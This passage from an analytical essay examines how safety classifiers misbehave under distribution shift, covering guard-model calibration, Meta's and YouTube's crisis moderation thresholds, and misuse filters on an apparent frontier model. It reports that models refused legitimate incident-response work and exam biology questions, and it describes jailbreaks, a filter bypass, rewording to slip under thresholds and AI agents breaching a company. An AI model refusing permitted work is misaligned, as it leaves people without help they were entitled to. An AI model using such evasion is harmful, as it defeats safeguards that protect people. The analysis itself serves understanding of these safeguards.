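Those networks are now old, and newer ones may do better. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which larger models with more training data tended to be more accurate and better calibrated under shift. Guard models are a more direct test for safeguards. People train these language models to judge whether a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, is safe. A guard model's score usually comes from the probabilities it assigns to words such as "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word.

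Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. All nine had average calibration errors above 10%, which the researchers regard as poor. For requests, the averages ran from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Llama-Guard, and for answers from 11.4% to 28.0%. Errors also differed widely between datasets. Llama-Guard's error was 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another made up of harmful requests.

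The researchers then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. WildGuard still classified these requests well, with an F1 score of 92.8% (a measure that combines precision and detection rate), but its ECE was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues found that guards are generally overconfident, but if both figures are right, overconfidence can't explain most of this calibration error. With an F1 score that high, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, so WildGuard must often have given correct verdicts with low confidence.

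A guard's calibration also depends on which chatbot it monitors. In the same tests, the second version of Llama-Guard had an ECE of 5.8% on answers written by the chatbot Qwen and 39.4% on answers written by Zephyr. A company that replaces its chatbot but keeps its old filter therefore causes a distribution shift, even if its users behave as before.

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections. They fitted temperature scaling on one small dataset and applied it to the rest, as a company with few labelled cases might have to. Contextual calibration gives the guard an empty input, measures which verdict it favours, and adjusts for that bias. Batch calibration estimates this bias from a large batch of unlabelled real cases. The table gives average ECE for four of the guards.

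| Guard and task | No correction | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard, requests | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| WildGuard, requests | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| HarmBench-Mistral, answers | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| MD-Judge, answers | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

No correction worked for every guard, but temperature scaling was the safest choice. It improved the average for answers in eight of the nine guards, by at most about three and a half points. Contextual calibration helped most guards a little with requests but made results much worse elsewhere.

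Guards may make these errors partly because they rely on superficial cues. Llama-Guard gave a single space a 75.5% probability of being safe. It gave the word "unsafe" on its own, which asks for nothing harmful, a probability of 18.2%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards' scores also vary when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning, and that training a guard to score paraphrases consistently also improves its calibration.

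More recent guards are better, but the problem remains. The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, so that a few striking words can't decide the result. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a strong existing guard. But the formula that converts this comparison into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of the requests to a chatbot are unsafe, correcting for that base rate lowers a score of 80% to about 4%. A company could still use the guard by choosing its threshold from experience, but it shouldn't read the score as the chance that a particular user means harm.

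Another approach is to have a second model estimate whether the guard is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests several such models on 13 datasets they were not trained on. All of them did better than assuming the guard is always correct, but the best expected calibration error (ECE) was still 20.6%.

### Fraud models in spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic changed how people shopped and worked within a few weeks. Many fraud and security systems use machine learning to spot departures from normal behaviour. *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them* (Kahn, 2020) reported that these systems struggled once nearly everyone's behaviour had changed. For example, someone working from home might use a company card on a personal laptop and have the goods delivered to a colleague's house. *New behaviors derail old training* reported that Featurespace, which sells fraud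 detection to banks and insurers, reworked its models after purchases of power tools and gardening supplies set off alerts.

Criminals also changed their behavior. An executive at Feedzai, another fraud-detection company, told Kahn about "sugar and rice" fraud, in which thieves used stolen cards to buy groceries instead of expensive goods such as airline tickets. Banks were also reporting a sharp rise in fraud, according to *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems*. More fraud makes a payment with a given score more likely to be fraudulent than before, while more odd but honest purchases make it less likely. A bank could not have known whether its scores were now too high or too low without checking a good number of payments.

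Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report a Bank of England survey from August 2020 in which about 35% of banks said that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. The survey covered all kinds of models, not only fraud detectors, and didn't measure how much worse they had become. Bholat and colleagues explain the decline partly by unemployment and missed mortgage payments, which fits models of lending risk better than fraud filters. They add that traditional models needed recalibrating too, so the problem was not unique to machine learning.

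A Mastercard executive saw no crisis, telling Kahn that people had moved their shopping online without greatly changing what they bought or how much they spent, so systems that combined several signals, such as the delivery address and the type of device, could easily handle the change. That is plausible for a card network with broad data on each customer, though the executive was describing the company's own product.

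The harm to honest customers was collateral. Michal Pechoucek, chief technology officer of the security company Avast, told Kahn that companies with too many false alarms raise their thresholds or turn the systems off, and that attackers may set off false alarms on purpose so that analysts relax before the real attack. A company that turns its detector off is only back where it would be without one, and none of these accounts describes a backfire.

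### Long conversations with ChatGPT

A very long conversation with a chatbot is also an unusual condition, because most exchanges are short. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. By the definitions used earlier, this is a miss. It could become a backfire if people confided in ChatGPT because its first responses had been careful, and then got harmful answers they would not otherwise have sought.

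The weakening that OpenAI described was in the chatbot's trained behaviour, but the company also disclosed that its classifier for blocking harmful content had sometimes scored content as less severe than it was. OpenAI was adjusting the classifier's thresholds. This could work, but if the scores are too low only in certain kinds of conversation, a lower threshold will also add false alarms in the others.

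Long conversations are difficult partly because a calibrated score only has to match the average risk across a group. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask a certain question about medicines is in danger. A score of 0.1% is then calibrated for that question, but it is far too low for someone who talked about suicide an hour earlier. To score that person more accurately, the safeguard has to use the earlier messages.

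OpenAI has since worked on this. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a test of long conversations where failure was especially likely. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. It also reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A success rate of 95% can't improve by half, so either the second test was much harder or the 50% measures something else, such as failures avoided. OpenAI ran both tests itself and gave no starting level for the later figures. The progress is probably real, but its size is hard to judge, and OpenAI still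 calls the problem "a difficult, long-term challenge".

OpenAI found in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that long-running tasks led to failures its earlier tests had not caught. In November 2026, it reported that its monitors had mostly missed a new kind of misbehaviour.

### Can fresh data fix the scores?

Engineers may be able to handle much of this through routine maintenance, by watching for drift in the data and recalibrating or retraining models when it appears. Feedzai's chief science officer told Kahn that the company used to need at least a year of data to train a good fraud model but now needed only a few months, and that at a large national bank even five days would bring in tens of millions of transactions. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* recommends more continuous monitoring in place of one-off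 tests.

A small team could check high scores in an afternoon because the check doesn't take many cases. Suppose reviewers examine 50 randomly chosen posts that scored about 80%. About 40 of them will be harmful if the score is still accurate, but only about 22 will be if the base rate has fallen and the true probability of harm at that score is 44%.

Misses are much harder to check. If the harmful share of the posts that a filter lets through doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a random sample of 1,000 will contain on average two harmful posts instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers would need to read about 10,000 posts to be reasonably sure of the change. They would have to do this at the start of a crisis, when they are busiest, and conditions might change again before they finished.

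The labels may not exist yet. Five days of payments provide plenty of data, but a cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment. A model that learns only normal behaviour doesn't need labels, but if thieves are buying sugar and rice that week, it may learn to treat their purchases as normal too. For some harms, even experts disagree about the right label. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's responses to people in distress were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

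Drift detectors that compare today's inputs with last month's can give a useful early warning without labels. But they can't show whether the scores are now too high or too low, and they miss changes in the rules, like the ban on reselling masks, that leave the inputs as they were. Corrections without labels have a mixed record. Batch calibration, which uses only unlabelled cases, increased the average error on requests for all six guards that Liu and colleagues tested. They suspect that the share of harmful requests differed too much between datasets. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a 40% cut in calibration error on a set of medical images, with no data from the new conditions. However, the method filters fine visual detail out of some training images, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for payments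 or posts.

Combining several models is more promising. Ovadia and colleagues got their best results overall by averaging ten networks, and five gave most of the benefit. But Pechoucek warned that security systems that each raise their own alarms will produce more false alarms unless someone merges their results statistically. Averaging also can't supply information missing from all the models, such as how common the harm has become this week. Companies such as Meta have still changed their thresholds in the first days of a crisis, when they have few labelled cases to guide the choice.

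## Lowering the bar for removal in a crisis

A company that lowers its removal threshold is in effect putting a new price on two kinds of mistake. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive, here the removal of a harmless post, and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, or miss. Suppose a post has a probability *p* of being harmful. Removing it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of leaving it up is *p* × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to

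*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the best threshold. It depends only on how the two costs compare, so a crisis that makes both mistakes ten times as bad gives no reason to change it. The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the costs it implies:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrongful removal, compared with a miss | Harmless share of posts scoring exactly at the threshold |
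|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times as bad | 1 in 5 |
| 40% | two-thirds as bad | 3 in 5 |
| 25% | one-third as bad | 3 in 4 |

Meta reportedly used all three thresholds for Instagram comments in October 2023. At 80%, it was treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss, and at 25%, as only a third as bad, a twelvefold change.

That reading assumes calibrated scores, but the old scores are too low once harm becomes more common. If the number of hostile comments rises fivefold while the number of harmless ones stays the same, a comment that is 80% likely to be hostile will score only about 44%. After a tenfold rise, it will score about 29%. So a threshold of 40% could be right even for a company that still thought a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss. This justification does not apply if harmless comments about the war increase just as fast.

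### Meta after October 7, 2023

Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Instagram comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. Meta's filters normally removed a comment only if they rated it at least 80% likely to be hostile. Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, according to *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023). It later lowered the threshold to 25% in the Palestinian territories alone.

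According to Ynetnews, Meta explained the second cut by saying that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so matching the results in other regions required a lower threshold. Some of its own staff objected. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and the Journal story, Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), quotes an employee who wrote that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed".

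The dispute is partly about what equal treatment means. Meta was trying to equalise how much hostile material stayed up, while its critics wanted the same standard of proof for everyone. It also matters why hostile comments kept getting through. Palestinians may have been writing more of them, or the filter may have been worse at recognising them. Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. Suppose a filter catches 90% of hostile comments in one dialect while removing 2% of harmless ones, but has to remove 8% of harmless ones to catch as many in another. For every 20,000 harmless comments, speakers of the first dialect lose 400 and speakers of the second lose 1,600. Lowering the threshold to make up for the filter's weakness therefore removes more harmless comments from speakers of the dialect it handles badly.

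Meta also lowered its thresholds for posts in the classifiers that enforce four policies: violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, disclosed this in December 2023 without giving the new values. The change covered content from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta said the reason was safety. A lower threshold would catch harmful posts that might otherwise evade detection or that its reviewers had no time to check, but it would also remove more posts by mistake. UPI (2023) reported that in the first three days Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items, over seven times its daily rate in the previous two months. That count can't show how much harmful posting increased, because lowering a threshold increases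 removals even if nobody posts anything new.

One of the two removals the Board overturned involved an Instagram video, posted in the second week of November, that showed people, including children, dead and injured after a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta's systems removed it as graphic content, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that it broke the rules. No person reviewed the video either time. After the Board selected the case, Meta conceded that it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rule required for removal, and that the post should have had a warning screen anyway. The Board suspected that the lowered threshold had made matters worse. That is possible, but a video with such a high score might well have been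 removed under the old threshold too. The appeal is the clearer failure, because checking the classifier's score again was unlikely to reveal that the score was wrong.

The other video showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta banned footage of the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even in posts that condemned the attack, and had added this video to a bank of known footage so that its systems would remove copies automatically. Matching copies this way is closer to a fixed rule than to a learned score, and it worked as designed, removing a copy that a Facebook user posted about a week after the attack. The Oversight Board accepts in *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* that the ban was right at first, to protect the hostages' safety and dignity. But within that first week the hostages' families, including this woman's, had begun sharing such videos to campaign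 for their release. Meta started allowing the videos on about October 20 for accounts on a list that gets extra human review. It allowed them for everyone else on November 16 but didn't announce the change until December 5.

Of Meta's removals in this war, these came closest to backfiring. The ban was meant to protect hostages, but for several weeks it hindered families trying to save them. It is not known whether the ban put any hostage in greater danger, and it also kept some of the kidnappers' propaganda off the platform.

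Meta told the Oversight Board that its lower thresholds were temporary, but they were still in place on December 11, nine weeks after the attack. To soften the effect of mistakes, Meta had withheld strikes (account penalties that can lead to restrictions or suspension) when its systems removed posts for matching banked footage. The Board thought this helped but was "not sufficient" to protect people who were sharing evidence of abuses. Meta has apparently never announced a date on which it restored the old thresholds. Meta's page on the case, *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), is still dated December 19, 2023.

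The number of harmless posts removed because of the lower thresholds is also unknown. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases in which Meta removed or suppressed posts about the war, 1,049 of which involved peaceful support for Palestinians. The group found most of these cases by asking the public for them, and it cautions that they may not reflect the overall pattern. It blames vague rules about dangerous organisations and deference to governments as well as automation, so its cases can't isolate the effect of a threshold.

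### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's experience in spring 2020 is closer to an experiment, because the pandemic reduced human review for reasons unrelated to the videos. Normally, YouTube's machine-learning models flag suspect videos and human reviewers check them, finding millions each quarter that break no rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), with reviewers at home the company could either limit enforcement to what its remaining staff could check or let the software remove videos on its own. YouTube chose to rely more on the software, and for violent extremism and child safety it deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

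Removing reviewers lowers the bar for deletion even if the threshold stays the same, because the system now deletes videos it would have sent to a reviewer. A low threshold makes sense for review, since checking a harmless video wastes only a few minutes. Deleting that video does much more harm to its owner. By the rule above, a company that loses its reviewers should raise its threshold, unless missing a harmful video has also become worse.

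MyJoyOnline (2020) gives the number of appeals, and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* gives the total number of videos removed in the second quarter. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Successful appeals | 25% | 50% |
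| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals nearly doubled and reinstatements nearly quadrupled. If people whose videos YouTube wrongly removed were equally likely to appeal in both quarters, the share of removals that were mistakes roughly doubled. This is decent evidence that accuracy fell, though lockdown probably also changed what people uploaded.

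The table doesn't show how low accuracy was. If 10% of wronged uploaders appealed, about 7% of removals were mistakes in the first quarter and 14% in the second. If only 3% appealed, the figures are about 23% and 48%. The appeals data don't show which pair is closer to the truth. More than 97% of removals drew no appeal, and the people who appeal are not typical. People who post obviously forbidden videos have little reason to appeal, but so do the owners of harmless videos that hardly anyone watched, and most of the videos YouTube removed had ten views or fewer. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed, which gave wronged uploaders less reason to appeal. Mistakes may therefore have risen by more than the table suggests.

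Appeal statistics can mislead in other ways. In more than 300 of the cases that Human Rights Watch collected, users could not appeal at all. The Al-Shifa video would have been counted as an unsuccessful appeal, which would suggest that Meta was right to remove it. Appeals also don't reveal harmful content that the system failed to remove. YouTube could have estimated its true error rate by having people check a random sample of a few thousand removed videos, whether or not they had been appealed.

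YouTube's choice probably did leave fewer harmful videos up than limiting enforcement would have, so the wrongly removed ones count as collateral harm.

### Facebook's deleted coronavirus news

In March 2020, as Facebook was sending its contract moderators home, users found that the site was deleting links to legitimate coronavirus news as spam. Guy Rosen, who ran the company's integrity work, wrote on Twitter that the cause was a bug in an automated system for removing links to abusive websites, and that it had nothing to do with the missing moderators. The bug also removed posts on many other subjects, and Facebook restored them. It isn't clear whether the system used fixed rules or a trained model.

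If the aim was to reduce spam, this was collateral harm, like the deleted fire warnings. Facebook was also trying to reduce false beliefs about the virus, and it is harder to tell whether the bug increased them. Suppose a million people missed accurate articles that day, and one in 200 of them would otherwise have dropped a false belief. The bug would then have left 5,000 people misinformed. But if it also deleted false articles that would have misled 10,000 people, it still reduced the number of misinformed people overall. Nobody seems to have estimated either number, so the bug may have increased false beliefs, but this is unproven. The bug was also an accident, so it isn't evidence of what happens when a company lowers its threshold on purpose.

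### What a lower bar depends on

The platforms have a serious case for acting as they did. Reviewers can't absorb a sudden tenfold increase in comments, and a video of a killing may reach most of its audience before anyone checks it. Keeping the old threshold would have left more hostile comments up each day, because people were writing more of them. A company can't undo an attack that a post incited, whereas it can restore a post it deleted. Both companies withheld some strikes, and YouTube put extra staff on appeals. The Oversight Board, which is often critical of Meta, accepts that a crisis can justify temporary exceptional measures. The platforms also face conflicting demands from critics. Shtaya objects that the 25% threshold stifles Palestinians, and objects just as strongly that Meta left up incitement against them in Hebrew.

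This case for lowering the threshold holds only if missing a harmful post has become worse relative to removing a harmless one, the scores still mean roughly what they did before the crisis, people can get harmless posts restored while the posts still matter, and the company eventually returns the threshold to its earlier level.

In October 2023, it became more dangerous both to miss harmful posts and to remove legitimate ones. Hamas was broadcasting videos of hostages, and many people feared that it would livestream executions. But few journalists could get into Gaza, so ordinary people's videos were often the only record of what was happening. The Oversight Board warned that removing them could block information people there needed for their safety. By mid-November, the Board noted, Meta was no longer dealing with terrorists broadcasting their atrocities, yet the threshold for removal was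 still low.

A warning screen can make this trade-off much easier. As an invented example, suppose that leaving up a harmful post does 1 unit of harm and wrongly removing a harmless one does 4, which gives the usual removal threshold of 80%. Suppose also that a screen prevents four-fifths of the harm from a harmful post, and does 0.5 units of harm when put on a harmless one. The least harmful policy is then to leave up posts that score below about 38%, screen those from there to about 95%, and remove only those above that. The company acts on far more posts than it would without screens, but deletes fewer. A screen is no use against a direct call to violence. It would often be the better tool for graphic footage, but the Board found that Meta's systems didn't seem set up to apply one to graphic videos posted to condemn violence.

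The scores probably no longer matched the real chance of harm. Meta knew it had a problem with Hebrew, because it had decided not to use its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments for lack of data, according to Shtaya. *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (The Guardian, August 2024) reported that Meta still had no system for evaluating its moderation in Hebrew, though it had one for Arabic. If a score of 25% in a poorly understood dialect meant a 10% chance of harm, Meta was removing nine harmless comments at that score for each hostile one, as though leaving up a hostile comment were nine times as bad as removing a harmless one, which presumably nobody at Meta had decided.

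Meta was slow to make corrections. It restored the Al-Shifa video within about three weeks, but only after the Board had chosen it out of many appeals. When Meta began allowing everyone to post the hostage videos, it didn't restore the copies it had removed before November 16. People had to post them again, and Meta took almost three more weeks to announce that this was allowed.

A company has little reason to hurry to restore the normal threshold after a crisis. A harmful post that gets through may become a news story that names the company, while wrongful removals are scattered among people who mostly never learn how many others were affected. The simplest remedy is to give the lower threshold an expiry date on the day it takes effect, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

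### Raising the bar again

Meta eventually changed course, though not because a crisis had ended. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything, and acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta then raised thresholds, switched off the systems that made the most mistakes and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% of what users saw, which Meta attributed partly to these changes and partly to more people sharing it.

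By Meta's count, the extra misses were few, but outside groups disagree. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* describes a dramatic increase in antisemitism and extremism. Both sides may be right, because Meta loosened some of its rules at the same time and its figures leave out hateful comments that the new rules permit. The rule changes also make it impossible to tell from the groups' findings how much of the increase came from the thresholds.

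Zuckerberg kept the filters for illegal and very serious violations. Missing child sexual exploitation, for example, does so much harm that the threshold rule seems to justify a very low bar. But a wrongful ban for child abuse is also far worse for the person banned than a deleted comment. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about wrongful bans, many of them over child sexual exploitation rules. A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then confirmed the ban. Instagram apologised and restored the account at the end of July, then banned him again within hours of the BBC asking Meta about his case. Meta denied that the problem extended beyond Facebook Groups and has not explained these bans, so low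 thresholds are only one possible cause.

The complaints have continued. A petition for explanations and human review of appeals had more than 60,000 signatures by July 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) drew over 750 public comments, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Meta says its newer AI systems catch 10% more violations than human reviewers, and it blames its older tools for all five bans the New York Times asked about. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta staff told the Guardian the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English, and that depleted teams make mistakes harder to fix.

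Although Ryan had waited more than two months, Meta can promise quick human review when it has to. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts, and the company blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that Meta, under threat of daily fines from the electoral court, listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

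## Misuse filters that cannot tell a defender from an attacker

Rereading a message to an AI model often doesn't settle whether a misuse filter should block it, whereas a reviewer at Meta can usually settle an appeal by looking at the post again. Suppose someone pastes malicious code into a chatbot and asks how it works. The sender might be a hospital's security officer who has just found the code on a server, or a criminal who has bought it and wants to adapt it. If their messages are identical, neither a person nor a machine can tell from the text who sent which.

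Work like this is called dual-use because the same knowledge serves good and harmful ends. It is common in biology too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

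### What the text can't show

Suppose 100 people send the same question about a piece of malicious code, and one of them is a criminal. A filter that has only the text to go on must treat all 100 alike. It can block them all, which produces 99 false positives, or let them all through, which produces one miss. More training data wouldn't help, because even a perfectly calibrated filter would give every sender the same 1% chance of being a criminal.

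Some filter errors come from ordinary inaccuracy rather than ambiguity. One of Anthropic's filters blocked a school exam question about natural selection in giraffes. The text itself shows that the question is harmless, so engineers can train the filter to recognise that. Training cannot remove the errors caused by ambiguous text. Reducing those takes information from outside the text, such as proof that the user works for the hospital. Attackers can also increase the ambiguity. Anthropic notes that sophisticated ones make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

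Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as its most capable public model. Its misuse filters are trained classifiers. A post by Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
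| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

For high-risk work such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user can claim to have authorization, but a filter cannot verify that from the text alone. Even the category of work that Anthropic prohibits includes some techniques that defenders use regularly.

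In *AI #173*, the commentator Zvi argues that nobody can separate offensive from defensive ability this finely without taking away much of a model's ability to code. An episode from Fable 5's first weeks gives this view some support. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier now blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

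### The defenders at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into such filters in July 2026 while investigating a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. An automated safeguard had already helped detect the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to separate real warning signs from the daily noise in its security data, and that connecting several of these signs exposed the intrusion.

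The defenders then had to find out what the agents had done. The log contained more than 17,000 events, which would have taken a person about 1,400 hours to read at five minutes each. The team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending large amounts of real attack material to commercial models, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes the company's later technical report, which says Claude Opus and Fable refused "a large part of that work".

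The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, without a provider's filter. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. The attack data and the credentials in it also never left Hugging Face's own systems, which was an advantage over its first choice. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

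Hugging Face attributes the refusals to filters that can't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, which is probably only part of the explanation. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that its Fable 5 filters aren't meant to block, so some of these refusals look like mistakes that better training could reduce. Other requests may have been ambiguous, since asking how a working exploit works is close to asking how to write one. The published accounts don't include a count of each kind.

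People with full access to the evidence had trouble too. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, reports in a post for the security-training organisation SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff couldn't tell leftover test code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence).

### Did the refusals make the attack worse?

The filters backfired here if the attack did more damage than it would have if the same models had been available without filters. That depends largely on how much time the defenders lost. Nobody has published a figure, but the dates set an upper limit. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack from July 9 to July 13, a Monday. On Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and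 had already analysed the log with GLM-5.2. The refusals therefore delayed the defenders by about three days at most, and probably much less, because they also completed the successful analysis in that time.

The attack was also over, or nearly over, by the time anyone asked Claude for help. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* also places the refusals after detection, during the log analysis. Delays in the analysis can still allow damage, since a stolen password works until somebody revokes it. But according to Lee, Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact, and the company says the agents took no user data.

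A slow alarm may have mattered more than the refusals. The agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that this didn't always happen before. Lee adds that the agents' early probing produced only weak signals, each below the alarm threshold.

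The refusals made the defenders' work harder and probably slower, but there is no evidence that they increased the damage. The incident is also poor evidence on whether filters stop attackers, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test. The attack never had to get past the filters that ordinary customers face.

### Fable 5's safety margin

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about security, biology or chemistry, the user normally gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, instead of a refusal. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic expected either case to occur in fewer than 5% of sessions.

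It also set the filters to catch many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To take an invented example, suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones score 60 or more when written plainly. An attacker rewords a request so that its score drops from 70 to 45. A filter that blocks at 60 would now let it through, but one that blocks at 30 would still catch it. The lower threshold also makes every harmless request scoring between 30 and 60 a false positive. Under the threshold rule for removing posts, a low threshold makes sense if a miss could be catastrophic and a false positive only means that a weaker model answers.

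The fallback reduces the harm from a false positive only if the weaker model will do the task. It may not have helped much at Hugging Face, where the team got refusals from Opus as well as Fable.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough for a model that could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks.

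This is compatible with a fallback rate below 5%, because most people ask about neither biology nor security. If 4% of sessions touch on one of the two and the filters send all of them to Opus, the overall rate is 4%, but a biologist gets no use out of Fable 5. The 5% figure also includes correct flags and counts sessions rather than requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK read it as one and reported that legitimate security prompts had triggered the fallback much more often in tests, which could easily be true even if the overall rate is below 5%.

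### Counting blocked questions

The most detailed outside measurement is a small user-run test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. It gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
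| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Anthropic meant the filter to block almost all biology, so it was mostly working as intended when it blocked school biology questions. The surprise is that it let four virology questions through. The write-up treats the higher block rate for school biology as a misfire, but with only 15 questions per subject, the difference may also be luck. If the filter's true block rate were the same for both subjects, a gap this wide would still turn up about one time in ten.

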